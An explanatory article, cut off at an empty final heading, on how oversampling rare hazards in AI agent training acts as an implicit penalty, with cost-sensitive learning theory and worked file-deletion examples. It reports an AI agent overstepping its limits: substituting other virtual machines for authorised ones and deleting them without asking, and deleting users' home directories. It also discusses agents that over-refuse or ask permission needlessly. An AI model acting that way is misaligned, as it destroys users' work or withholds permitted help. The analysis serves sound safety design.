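# Oversampling rare hazards as an implicit encoding of asymmetric costs

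## What is hazard oversampling, and what is the disagreement about?

Hazard oversampling, or enrichment for short, means training an AI agent on dangerous situations more often than it will meet them in real use. A designer might fill a driving simulator with icy roads even though the finished car will rarely drive on ice. Designers do this because an agent learns little about events it almost never sees. But unless something corrects for the oversampling, the agent can come out of training behaving as if the danger were common, which works much like raising the cost of an accident. The disagreement is over whether designers should remove this side effect, keep it, or keep some of it.

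### Agents, policies and rewards

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, and observes the result. Many current agents are language models with tools, such as a command line, a file system or a web browser. These tools make mistakes more serious, because an agent that misreads a request can wipe a disk instead of just writing a bad answer.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, write it as the probability that the agent takes a given action in a given state. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result by the designers' standards. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task repeatedly, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. Each attempt is called an episode.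 OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes them as learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

The algorithm increases the average reward over the training episodes, so the result depends on the size of the rewards and on which situations come up and how often. The training mix is the proportion of each kind of situation in training. A situation's deployment frequency is how often it occurs when the agent is in real use. The two can differ, and designers often make them differ deliberately for rare dangers.

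### The file-deletion example

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete some files. The files are nearly always disposable, but occasionally they are someone's only copy. The situation is ambiguous because the agent can't tell from what it observes which case it is in. The agent can act by deleting the files, or hold back by refusing, asking for confirmation, or taking a slower but safe route such as moving the files to an archive.

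| | Files are disposable | Files are the only copy (the hazard) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for deleting | 1 | −L |
| Reward for holding back | 0 | 0 |
| Odds in deployment | 1000 | 1 |
| Odds in training | 20 | 1 |

The letter L stands for the penalty, the reward lost when the agent acts and the hazard is real. The enrichment factor, k, is the odds of a hazard in the training mix divided by its odds in deployment. Here that is 1/20 divided by 1/1000, so k = 50. (Odds of 1 to 1000 mean one hazard for every thousand ordinary requests, a probability of 1/1001. Dividing the two probabilities would give about 47.7, which is close, but odds keep the arithmetic clean.)

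The numbers are invented, but the situation is real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that an instruction as plain as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described the most common pattern. The agent was running with full access and without a sandbox, the isolated area that limits what a program can touch. It tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen at all.

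Those were errors of execution more than misjudged risks. A case in the GPT-5.6 card comes closer to the example. A user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of its family, could not find their names where it looked. Instead of asking, which would have taken the user a few seconds, it substituted three other machines and ran the cleanup on those. OpenAI reports that the model later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them may have been lost.

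### Why designers enrich

In 10,000 training episodes of the file-deletion request, there are about 10 hazards at deployment frequency and about 476 at the enriched rate. If the agent deletes in half of the episodes, it sees the consequences of a bad deletion only about 5 times at deployment frequency, compared with about 238 times at the enriched rate.

The small number of hazards also makes learning unstable. Learning algorithms usually adjust the policy after each batch of episodes. In a batch of 1,000 at deployment frequency, the chance of no hazard is about 37 per cent. So in more than a third of batches deletion never goes wrong, and every adjustment favours more of it. When a batch contains two or three hazards, the policy shifts sharply the other way if L is large. Frank and colleagues give this as their reason for oversampling. They say that when rare events occur at their natural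 rate, conventional algorithms are likely to converge slowly and their estimates may vary widely from run to run. Their examples are a failed link in a computer network, a gust of wind that rolls a robot over, and sudden turmoil in a market where a program invests.

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), which concerns simulated safety tests, gives a rule of thumb that the relative error in estimating a rare event's probability is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of occurrences. The error is about 32 per cent with ten expected occurrences and below 5 per cent with 476.

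Developers of language-model agents also stage hazards in training. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while they were working. When training GPT-5.3-Codex, it therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and it rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI does not state how often these conflicts arose in training compared with real use, or whether it reweighted them, so readers cannot compute an enrichment factor.

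### Undoing enrichment with importance weights

Designers can oversample hazards and still have the agent learn from the true frequencies. The tool is the importance weight, a multiplier on each training example. *LEADER* (2022), a paper on planning for self-driving vehicles, gives the general definition: the probability of the example under the true distribution, divided by its probability under the distribution that the designers actually sampled from. For undoing enrichment, the true distribution is deployment and the sampling distribution is the training mix. In the file-deletion example:

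- a hazard episode has weight (1/1001) ÷ (1/21), or about 0.021;
- an ordinary episode has weight (1000/1001) ÷ (20/21), or about 1.05.

The second weight is exactly k = 50 times the first. The weights restore the deployment frequencies, since 476 hazards at 0.021 count as about 10 episodes and 9,524 ordinary requests at 1.05 count as about 9,990. The agent can still learn from 476 separate hazards, but together they influence the policy only as much as about ten unweighted ones would. Enrichment is called corrected if it uses such weights and uncorrected if it does not.

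Frank and colleagues' algorithm uses the same two formulas. It starts by giving a rare event a 50% chance of occurring at every step of the simulation, weights each step accordingly, and then adjusts the sampling rate as it learns how much the rare events contribute to the total reward. It requires the designers to know the event's true probability, for instance from a model of how often network links fail.

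Severity still affects how often an outcome should be sampled under this scheme. *LEADER* points out that the sampling distribution with the least noise favours outcomes with large values in either direction, so the agent should practise a disaster more than a nuisance of equal frequency. But because of the weights, the extra practice makes the agent's estimate of the disaster more precise without making the disaster count for more.

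### Asymmetric costs

The agent in the example can make two kinds of error: it can delete an only copy, which costs L, or hold back from deleting files that nobody needed, which forfeits a reward of 1. Costs are asymmetric when they differ by type of error, as they do here for any L above 1. Most designers would want L to be far above 1 for a lost archive.

A test can easily measure one of these errors and miss the other. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports a test in which it plants user changes in the agent's workspace and checks whether the agent overwrites them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, a little below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, both models scored 0.44. An agent that changed nothing would presumably score very well on avoidance alone and very badly on the combined measure. OpenAI also has a test environment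 for whether the agent asks permission needlessly, when the task is clear and no policy requires it.

Training can greatly reduce the first error. OpenAI trained its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to pause for the user's approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in simulated workplaces, the rate of destructive actions was 2.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0 per cent for Astra, with neither model shown the approval policy during the tests. The tests were adversarial, with vague instructions and confusingly similar files, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. They also count only harmful outcomes, so an agent that paused too often would score just as well.

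### Remove the bias, keep it, or keep part of it

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both errors with a driving example. Ice is rare on the roads and hard to spot in advance. If training oversamples ice, the driver may become overly pessimistic and crawl along in fair weather. If training samples ice at its true rate, the driver may do best on average but still fail to drive safely when ice appears. A bad correction can leave users with either problem.

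One position is to restore deployment frequencies. Designers sample hazards as heavily as learning requires, apply importance weights, and express the full severity of the harm in the reward. In the file-deletion example, k then affects only how well the agent learns, and only L represents how bad a lost file is. Frank and colleagues apply the weights while estimating how well a fixed policy performs. *FIRE* (2022) applies them while the policy is still changing, to help a network operator decide when to move services between machines and when to keep backups in case of rare failures. To reach the same goal, Jiang and colleagues let training favour difficult conditions but replace the outcome at each step with a simulated one, drawn according to how likely ice really is given everything the driver has observed so far.

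Another position is to leave the bias in, because harm matters more than lost convenience. Training on a hazard at fifty times its natural odds makes the agent hold back more readily, which on this view is reasonable for an agent that can do irreversible damage. The training mix then encodes some of the asymmetry between the two errors. This may count the same harm twice, depending on what the designers have already put into L.

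The correction can also be partial, so that hazards weigh more than their deployment frequency warrants but less than their share of the training mix. One way to do this is to raise every importance weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in the file-deletion example become about 0.14 for a hazard and 1.02 for an ordinary request. The agent then learns as if about one request in 140 were a hazard, which reduces the enrichment factor from 50 to about 7. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* also softens its weights with a parameter between 0 and 1, but it does so to test a system rather than train an agent, and for a reason unrelated to caution. A long simulation multiplies many weights together, and without softening the less likely runs would end up with a weight of practically zero.

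## Why does changing the sampling rate amount to changing the costs?

The equivalence between oversampling hazards and using a larger penalty comes from research on classifiers, which are programs that assign each example to a class. A classifier makes one decision per example, and its decisions don't change which examples come next, so the argument is easier to follow for a classifier than for an agent that acts over many steps. The file-deletion agent counts as a classifier if its only job is to sort requests into positives (hazards, where it should hold back) and negatives (ordinary requests).

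The average cost of its mistakes per request is then:

(share of hazards × cost of missing one × fraction missed) + (share of ordinary requests × cost of a false alarm × fraction held back)

Only the two fractions depend on the classifier. Each is multiplied by a share and a cost, and Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the best classifier stays the same as long as the ratio between the two products of share and cost does. Ling and Sheng (2008) state in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that doubling the frequency of positives (strictly, their odds) has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss or halving the cost of a false alarm.

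### The optimal threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table of four costs. Write c(i, j) for the cost of treating an example as class i when it is really class j, with 1 for a hazard and 0 for an ordinary request. Suppose the classifier puts the probability of a hazard at p. Holding back then costs p·c(1,1) + (1 − p)·c(1,0) on average, and deleting costs p·c(0,1) + (1 − p)·c(0,0). Holding back is at least as cheap when p reaches the threshold

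p* = [c(1,0) − c(0,0)] / [c(1,0) − c(0,0) + c(0,1) − c(1,1)].

The numerator is how much more a false alarm costs than the right decision. The denominator is that amount plus how much more a missed hazard costs than the right decision. Elkan requires both differences to be positive, since otherwise one of the two actions is always best.

In the file-deletion example, c(0,0) is −1 because a reward is a negative cost. A missed hazard costs L, and holding back costs nothing either way, so the formula reduces to p* = 1/(1 + L). With L = 99 the threshold is 0.01, so the agent should hold back even when it estimates a 98 per cent chance that the files are disposable. The best action may be the one that suits the less likely class, which Elkan considers the essence of the subject.

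The threshold can also vary from case to case. Elkan describes a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 per cent of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud reaches about 15 per cent, and a $1,000 payment when it reaches about 4 per cent.

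### Changing the training set instead of the threshold

Most learning algorithms aim for accuracy. They count every error the same, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A designer who wants decisions at 0.01 can lower the threshold after training, or can alter the training set so that the learner's 0.5 falls in the right place. Elkan's Theorem 1 gives the size of the alteration. To make a learner with threshold p0 behave as if its threshold were p*, multiply the number of negatives by

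[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p0)/p0].

The formula has a short proof in terms of odds, although Elkan warns that the proof is harder than the formula. Suppose that a fraction p of the requests that look alike to the classifier are hazards, so that the odds are p/(1 − p). Multiplying the number of negatives by m divides those odds by m. The learner starts to hold back where the new odds equal p0/(1 − p0), and the designer wants this to happen where the old odds equal p*/(1 − p*). So p*/(1 − p*), divided by m, must equal p0/(1 − p0), and solving for m gives the formula.

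For p* = 0.01 and p0 = 0.5, the first bracket is 0.01/0.99, or 1/99, and the second is 1, so the designer keeps every hazard and one in 99 ordinary requests. A log of 100,000 ordinary requests and 100 hazards shrinks to about 1,010 ordinary requests and all 100 hazards. This is enrichment with k = 99, and a learner trained only for accuracy on the smaller log will behave as though L were 99.

The same arithmetic also gives the penalty that a sampling rate implies. With the example's k of 50, a request that looks as likely to be hazardous as safe in the training mix has true odds of 1 to 50 of being hazardous, so the learner holds back whenever the true probability of a hazard is about 2 per cent or more. By choosing that sampling rate, the designer has set a penalty of 50 for a missed hazard, even if they never wrote one down.

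The second bracket in the formula accounts for learners whose threshold is not 0.5 to begin with. If the costs have already lowered the threshold to 0.01, the factor is 1, so the data should not be resampled.

A common way to handle rare classes is to resample until both classes are equally common. This has the same effect as setting the cost of a miss to the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones, which SLDS-LMU's lecture slides, *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, list as a common heuristic. In the file-deletion example, the heuristic sets L to 1000, whatever the files are worth. The threshold becomes 1/1001, which is exactly the deployment frequency of the hazard, so the agent holds back on any request that looks even slightly riskier than average. That may be far too cautious for a folder of old screenshots and not cautious enough for a company's only database. Volk and Singer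 (2021) similarly point out in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* that the cost of missing a severe illness, relative to a false alarm, can be much higher than the ratio of healthy to ill patients.

### Converting probabilities between base rates

Elkan's Theorem 2 deals with the probabilities themselves. Suppose that p is the correct probability of a hazard when hazards make up a fraction b of all requests (the base rate). If the base rate changes to b′, the correct probability becomes

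p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

This is Bayes' rule. In odds form, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the odds of b′ and divided by the odds of b. Going from the training mix to deployment therefore divides the odds by k. Suppose k = 50 and an agent trained on the enriched mix gives a request an 80 per cent chance of being a hazard, or odds of 4 to 1. The deployment odds are then 4/50 = 0.08, a chance of about 7 per cent. With L = 99, the agent should still hold back. With L = 5, which puts the threshold at 1/6, it should delete.

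Elkan points out that the theorem lets a designer train a model before knowing the deployment base rate. It is reasonable to train with half positives and convert the probabilities once the rate is known.

The theorem assumes that only the base rate differs between training and deployment. Hazards must look the same in both, and so must ordinary requests. Staged hazards can easily break this condition. If every precious folder in the simulator has "thesis" in its name and real ones mostly don't, the converted probability will be too high for some requests and too low for others, and no choice of k will correct both.

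Skipping the conversion also causes problems. *Horses or Zebras?* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of new diagnostic tests. Researchers first try these on samples in which half the people have the disease, because that design is cheapest, and the tests often fail in populations where hardly anyone has it.

### The Translation Theorem

Both of Elkan's theorems rely on probabilities, which many classifiers estimate poorly. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*, Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003) proved the Translation Theorem, which needs no probability estimates and allows each example to have its own cost.

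Each example consists of what the classifier observes, x, the true class, y, and a cost, c, which is what a mistake on this example costs over and above the right answer. Let D(x, y, c) be the probability of drawing the example from the original data, and let N be the average cost over those data. Now resample in proportion to cost, so that the new probability is

D̂(x, y, c) = (c/N) × D(x, y, c).

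Dividing by N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For any classifier h, write [h(x) ≠ y] for a quantity that is 1 when h is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then:

expected cost on the original data
= Σ D(x, y, c) × c × [h(x) ≠ y]
= N × Σ D̂(x, y, c) × [h(x) ≠ y]
= N × error rate on the resampled data.

The middle step replaces c × D with N × D̂, by the definition of D̂. Since N is the same for every classifier, the classifier with the fewest errors on the resampled data also has the lowest expected cost on the original data.

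The file-deletion example with L = 99 can be used to check this. The average cost N is (1000 × 1 + 1 × 99)/1001, or about 1.098. Hazards make up 99/1099 of the resampled data, so an agent that always deletes is wrong about 9 per cent of the time on that data. Multiplying this error rate by N gives an expected cost of about 0.099 per request, which matches the direct calculation, 99/1001. An agent that always holds back is wrong on the other 91 per cent, which gives an expected cost of just under 1.

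The proof covers every classifier, including bad ones, so the equivalence holds even if the learner has not found the right answer. It also holds in reverse. If a training mix over-represents some examples and the algorithm merely counts errors, the training is cost-sensitive, with costs proportional to the over-representation, whether or not the designer intended it.

But the theorem compares whole distributions, and a learner sees only a finite sample. How the designer draws that sample turns out to matter.

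### Weights, copies and rejection sampling

The most direct method is to weight each training example by the cost of misclassifying it. Ling and Sheng describe a version for C4.5, a standard algorithm for building decision trees, which classify an example through a series of tests. Weighting uses all the data, but it only works with algorithms that accept weights.

Other algorithms need a resampled training set. Zadrozny and colleagues showed that drawing examples with probabilities in proportion to their costs, and putting each one back after drawing it, leads to overfitting. The costly examples appear many times, and the learner picks up the quirks of individual examples instead of the general pattern. This could happen in a decision tree when a branch ends in 60 copies of one hazard. The branch looks well supported, though all the evidence comes from a single folder. If the algorithm sets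 some data aside to check which branches to keep, copies of that folder may be in both portions, so the branch passes the check. Ling and Sheng leave open whether keeping the copies apart would solve the problem.

*Horses or Zebras?* explains that two copies of an example have the same effect on fitting a model as one copy with a weight of two. But they are not equivalent when judging how certain the result is, because the data contain one unusually valuable zebra, not "a small herd of zebra clones".

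Zadrozny and colleagues propose rejection sampling as an alternative. The designer goes through the data once, making no copies, and keeps each example with probability c/Z, where c is the example's cost and Z is at least the highest cost. With L = 99 and Z = 99, this keeps every hazard and about one ordinary request in 99, as Theorem 1 prescribes.

The drawback is that it throws away a lot of data. Costing, the method that Zadrozny and colleagues recommend, compensates by repeating the draw, training a separate classifier on each small sample, and combining their predictions. Every hazard appears exactly once in each sample, alongside a different set of ordinary requests.

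All of these methods work with a fixed set of examples. A designer with a simulator can generate new hazards instead of copying old ones, which avoids the problem of clones as long as the new hazards vary.

### How closely the methods agree in practice

The agreement is exact for logistic regression, which adds up the evidence for a class and converts the total into a probability. According to *Horses or Zebras?*, if the true probabilities have this form, then oversampling the positives, adjusting their prior probability and raising the penalty for missing them all give the same result. For oversampling, this holds only on average, because sampling is random. All three change only the intercept, the constant from which the sum starts. Oversampling the positives by a factor of k raises the intercept by the natural logarithm of k, about 3.9 for k = 50.

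Real data rarely fit so neatly. The documentation of mlr, a machine-learning package for the R programming language, applies logistic regression to a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applicants, of whom 300 were bad risks. Lending to a bad risk costs 5, and turning away a good one costs 1. The threshold is therefore 1/6, and the matching weight on bad risks is 5. These are the results on applicants whom the model had not seen in training:

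| Method | Average cost per applicant | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5, no adjustment | 0.846 | 25% |
| Weight of 5 on bad risks | 0.568 | 36% |
| Bad risks oversampled 5 times | 0.553 | 36% |
| Threshold tuned to 0.106 | 0.527 | not given |
| Weight tuned to 8 | 0.514 | 40% |

Weighting and oversampling by the same factor give costs within 3 per cent of each other. Both make many more mistakes than the unadjusted model, but at about two thirds of the cost. The tuned settings are more telling. Searching separately for the best threshold and the best weight, mlr arrived at 0.106 and 8. By Theorem 1 a threshold of 0.106 corresponds to a weight of about 8.4, so the two searches found nearly the same answer, and both found the theoretical value too timid. (The tuned costs are a little flattering, because mlr chose the settings on the same applicants that it used for scoring.)

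Elkan considers this cost table incoherent. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. He is right about the bookkeeping, and total costs calculated from the table will be wrong. But correcting the table so that refusal costs nothing in either case and a repaid loan earns 1 doesn't change the threshold, which is still 1/6.

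Maloof (2003), in *Learning When Data Sets are Imbalanced and When Costs are Unequal*, ran a broader comparison on the task of finding rooftops in aerial images. Software had picked out 17,829 candidate shapes, and an expert had labelled 781 of them as rooftops. Maloof knew that missing a rooftop was much worse than a false alarm but could not work out how much worse, so he compared the methods over a range of trade-offs.

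The ROC curve plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, at every threshold. For the file-deletion agent, the curve would show what share of ordinary requests it must hold back on to catch a given share of the hazards.

Maloof trained on 60 per cent of the candidates and tested on the rest. He made ten training sets with fewer and fewer non-rooftops, and another ten with each rooftop copied ten times, twenty times and so on. He repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results. With naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, both kinds of resampling gave ROC curves almost identical to the one he got by moving the threshold. With C5.0, the commercial successor to C4.5, the curves were similar but less close. He concluded that resampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost table produce nearly the same classifiers,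 but noted that he had tested only one dataset and two learners.

Maloof's curves show that resampling can reach the same trade-offs as varying a threshold, which is also a weaker result than exact equivalence. Two methods can produce the same curve but give different points on it for the same nominal cost, so the curves don't establish that enrichment by 50 gives the same trade-off as a penalty of 50.

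The experiment also shows that resampling can be clumsy. To make rooftops 90 per cent of the training set, Maloof would have needed about 196 copies of each one, or more than 153,000 in all, whereas moving a threshold requires no extra examples.

### Elkan's advice against rebalancing

Elkan shows how to rebalance a training set correctly but advises against doing it. He recommends training on the original data and applying the costs to the classifier's probabilities when making each decision. One practical advantage is that the same classifier then works for any costs. If a user's files are worth more than expected, the designer can change one number instead of retraining.

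Elkan's main reason is that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard learning methods produce. Naive Bayes builds a separate statistical model of each class and combines the models with the base rate. Removing negatives changes the base rate but affects the models only by leaving less data to fit them. The probabilities from naive Bayes tend to be too extreme, but they usually rank examples correctly, so Elkan suggests finding a good threshold by experiment.

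Decision trees are more complicated because the base rate can affect both how a tree is grown and how it is pruned. An algorithm grows a tree by choosing the questions that best separate the classes. Elkan proved that under one measure of separation, based on √(p(1 − p)), the choice of question doesn't depend on the base rate, and he argues that the base rate has only a small effect under the usual measures. In pruning, the algorithm cuts back branches that seem unnecessary. When positives are rare, C4.5 often prunes the whole tree down to a single answer, "negative", which is useless if missing a positive is a serious error. Rebalancing would make a difference here, but Elkan prefers to leave the tree unpruned and smooth the probabilities at the ends of its branches, so that a branch ending in three examples, all hazards, isn't given a hazard probability of 1.

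This case is narrower than the general wording of the advice suggests, because it covers Bayesian classifiers and decision trees and concerns resampling examples the designer already has. Staging new hazards adds information that resampling cannot. A designer who has staged hazards can still follow Elkan by using Theorem 2 to convert the classifier's output to the deployment base rate and then comparing the result with p*.

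An early experiment offers limited support for Elkan. Margineantu (2000), in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, tested methods on training and test data with different class frequencies. Two methods that corrected the probabilities and then applied the costs beat a decision tree with cost-weighted examples on every task. But the data were artificial, with five classes and only three cost tables. The weighted tree was also at a disadvantage because its weights could reflect only the average cost of misclassifying each class, while the true cost also depended on which wrong class the tree predicted.

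According to Dmochowski and colleagues, fitting the model first and moving the threshold afterwards is optimal for any costs if there is enough data and the family of models includes one that gives the true probabilities. If the family doesn't include such a model, the designer has to choose where the model should be accurate, and the best choice depends on the costs. They illustrate this with a classifier that must use a straight line to separate two overlapping clouds of points, when the true boundary is curved. The best line rotates as the costs change, by a right angle from one extreme to the other. Weighting the examples can rotate the line in this way, but moving the threshold can only shift it without changing its angle.

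Their financial test used data on 1,000 past loan applicants at a German bank. Moving the threshold earned an average of 3.0 Deutsche Marks per applicant, and weighting earned 19.8. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7, so the averages alone are weak evidence that weighting is better, but a paired comparison across applicants favoured weighting at the 1 per cent significance level. Weighting had no substantial advantage on two small medical datasets. It may also overfit when costly examples are few, because the model then depends on a handful of cases.

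By this reasoning, Elkan's advice should suit large neural networks, which are flexible enough to come close to the true probabilities. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that it does in *Misaligned by Design*. They used networks to diagnose chest X-rays and treated a missed pneumonia as 99 times as important as other errors. They trained one set of networks with this weight and another without it, then adjusted the second set's predictions with what is in effect the formula of Theorem 2. Under a loss measure that also gave pneumonia 99 times the weight, the average loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with later adjustment. The worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted ones.

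Their explanation is that the weight reduces what the network gains by learning. With a weight of 99, the best prediction for a patient whose true chance of pneumonia is 5 per cent is 84 per cent, and for a patient at 50 per cent it is 99 per cent. Two very different patients end up with similar predictions, so the network has less to gain from telling them apart. (Very flexible networks can also end up ignoring the weights altogether, which is a separate problem.)

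The benefit was smaller in the final diagnoses than in the probabilities. Adjustment raised the score for pneumonia decisions from 0.292 to 0.309, but the two methods tied for an enlarged heart and for infiltration, a clouding of the lung. When Autor and colleagues left the costs out, using the unweighted networks' predictions without adjustment, the results were significantly worse than with weighted training.

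## Does the same exchange hold in reinforcement learning?

Sampling rate and reward size are also interchangeable in reinforcement learning, but for whole episodes rather than single decisions, because an agent's actions, unlike a classifier's answers, affect the situations it meets later. The designer therefore has to weight scenarios, which are the kinds of situations the simulator sets up at the start of an episode, such as a folder of disposable files or a folder containing the only copy of someone's work.

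### The scenario-mix identity

Let p(s) be the probability of scenario s in deployment and q(s) its probability in the training mix. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Write V(π, s) for the average return that policy π earns in scenario s. The policy's average return in training is then

Σ q(s) × V(π, s) = Σ p(s) × [q(s)/p(s)] × V(π, s).

The right-hand side multiplies and divides by p(s). Since V is an average of sums of rewards, the factor q(s)/p(s) can move inside and multiply each reward. Every policy therefore scores the same on the training mix as it would at deployment frequencies with all the rewards in scenario s multiplied by q(s)/p(s), so the best policy is also the same. Importance weights undo enrichment because they are the reciprocal of this factor, p(s)/q(s).

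In the file-deletion example, the factor is about 47.7 for hazards and 0.953 for ordinary requests. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so we can divide both factors by 0.953 to get 50 and 1. Enrichment with k = 50 therefore has the same effect as multiplying the rewards in the hazard scenario by 50 and leaving the others unchanged.

This can reverse the agent's behaviour. If L = 99 and all requests look alike to the agent, always deleting earns about 0.90 per request in deployment, while always holding back earns 0. In the training mix, always deleting earns (20 − 99)/21, or about −3.76. The agent learns to hold back every time, even though deleting earns more under the designer's own figures. Oversampling raises the effective penalty from 99 to 50 × 99 = 4,950.

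Decision theory has a similar result. In a 2018 article in *Risks*, the economist Drèze considers a sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores as a storm builds. A decision theorist offers the sailor bets on what will happen, but can't separate how likely the sailor thinks a broken mast is from how much it would matter. Expected utility multiplies each outcome's probability by a utility scale for that outcome, and choices reveal only the product. Drèze shows that actions or forecasts that shift the probabilities can sometimes separate the two, though he expects the conditions for this to fail in most situations. An engineer who sees only that an agent holds back has much the same problem, because enrichment and a large penalty can produce identical behaviour.

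*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a one-step version for language models, in which the prompt is the scenario and the model's whole answer is a single action. Multiplying a prompt's contribution to the update by a weight moves the model in the same direction, on average, as drawing that prompt more often by the same factor, though the size of the update differs. The weights depend on how often the model currently succeeds at each prompt, so the effective mix of prompts changes during training and the equivalence holds for one update at a time.

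A designer can also split the desired weight between sampling and the update. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) factors the total weight on a prompt into a sampling part and a part applied to the update. One of its methods sets each part to the square root of the desired weight. In the file-deletion example, a designer could reach a total factor of about 50 by enriching hazards about 7-fold and multiplying their rewards by about 7.

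### What the identity assumes

The identity holds only if every step of an episode is weighted by the same factor. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) explain what can go wrong when the weights vary from step to step. They study agents that learn from a fixed log of past behaviour, and they weight individual steps so that the log resembles one from a better policy. The weighted average reward is a valid estimate of what that policy would earn only if, after weighting, each state appears as often as the steps before it would lead there. If a designer copies the step "empty the folder" fifty times but keeps a single copy of "open the folder", no agent could have produced the resulting log.

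The scenario must also be independent of the agent's actions. Chance events partway through an episode can meet this condition. If a disk fails with a fixed probability, the simulator can draw the outcome at the start and hide it from the agent until the disk would fail. But an agent may cause a hazard itself, for instance by switching off the backups to save time. The probability of the hazard then depends on the policy, and no fixed factor relates the training mix to deployment.

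Finally, training and deployment must contain the same scenarios, though not in the same proportions. If designers stage a hazard that never occurs in deployment, p(s) is zero and no reward scaling can reproduce its influence. If they leave out a scenario that does occur, its factor is zero and training gives the agent no reason to behave well there. Importance weights can't correct this, since there are no examples to weight. Jiang and colleagues also assume that training and deployment share the same scenarios, and warn that a policy may do badly in conditions that training never samples.

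### Enrichment scales every reward in the hazard scenario

The identity multiplies every reward in the hazard scenario, including the penalty and the rewards for holding back. In the file-deletion example, the effective penalty is exactly k times L only because holding back earns 0.

Suppose instead that holding back from deleting an only copy earns 5, perhaps because the user is grateful for the warning. With L = 99, the gap between the two actions in the hazard scenario is 104, and enrichment by 50 widens it to 5,200. Without enrichment, a designer would need a penalty of 5,195 to get the same gap, not 50 × 99 = 4,950. Still, with only two actions, some penalty always works, because the choice depends on a single gap and the penalty can make that gap any size.

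With three actions, this is no longer true in general. Suppose the agent can delete, ask the user, or refuse. Asking about disposable files is a slight nuisance, so it earns 0.8 instead of 1. Asking about an only copy earns -10, because the user spends an afternoon searching through old backups before saying no. Refusing earns 0 either way. Consider a group of requests that look alike to the agent, with one hazard for every 100 ordinary requests in deployment. The last three columns of the table give the total rewards for the whole group.

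| Action | Reward if disposable | Reward if only copy | Total as designed | Total with hazards enriched 50 times | Total with deletion penalty multiplied by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | −99 | 1 | −4,850 | −4,850 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −10 | 70 | −420 | 70 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As designed, the agent should ask. Enrichment makes it refuse instead, whereas raising the penalty for deletion leaves it asking, however large the increase. Both methods have the same effect on the weight given to deletion, but enrichment also multiplies the weight given to the cost of asking, the user's wasted afternoon, by 50. To reproduce the effect through rewards, the designer would have to scale that cost as well.

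If asking were harmful because users sometimes approve a deletion without reading the question, the harm would come from lost files, and a larger penalty for lost files would affect asking too. Enrichment can also push the agent towards asking if a question about an only copy is valuable, say because it prompts the user to make a backup.

Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describe a related limit for classifiers: when there are three or more classes, giving each class a weight cannot always express a table of costs. To express the costs, the ratio of any two classes' weights must equal the cost of mistaking the first class for the second divided by the cost of the reverse mistake. With two classes this is a single condition, which can always be met, but three classes create three conditions that may contradict one another. For example, if A must weigh twice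 as much as B, and B twice as much as C, then A must weigh four times as much as C, but the costs of confusing A and C may require a different ratio.

Zhou and Liu tested the usual way of setting weights, which adds up the costs of each class's possible mistakes. Across 20 datasets with three or more classes, it significantly reduced costs on only 8 when the conditions were compatible and on 7 when they weren't. Their method solves for the weights if a solution exists, and otherwise trains a separate classifier for each pair of classes and combines their predictions by voting. It reduced costs on 15 datasets when the conditions were compatible and on 17 when they weren't. Their problem has several true classes, while the file-deletion agent has two scenarios and three actions. In both, though, a few sampling rates have to represent a larger number of separate costs.

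### Non-uniform sampling as a change of loss

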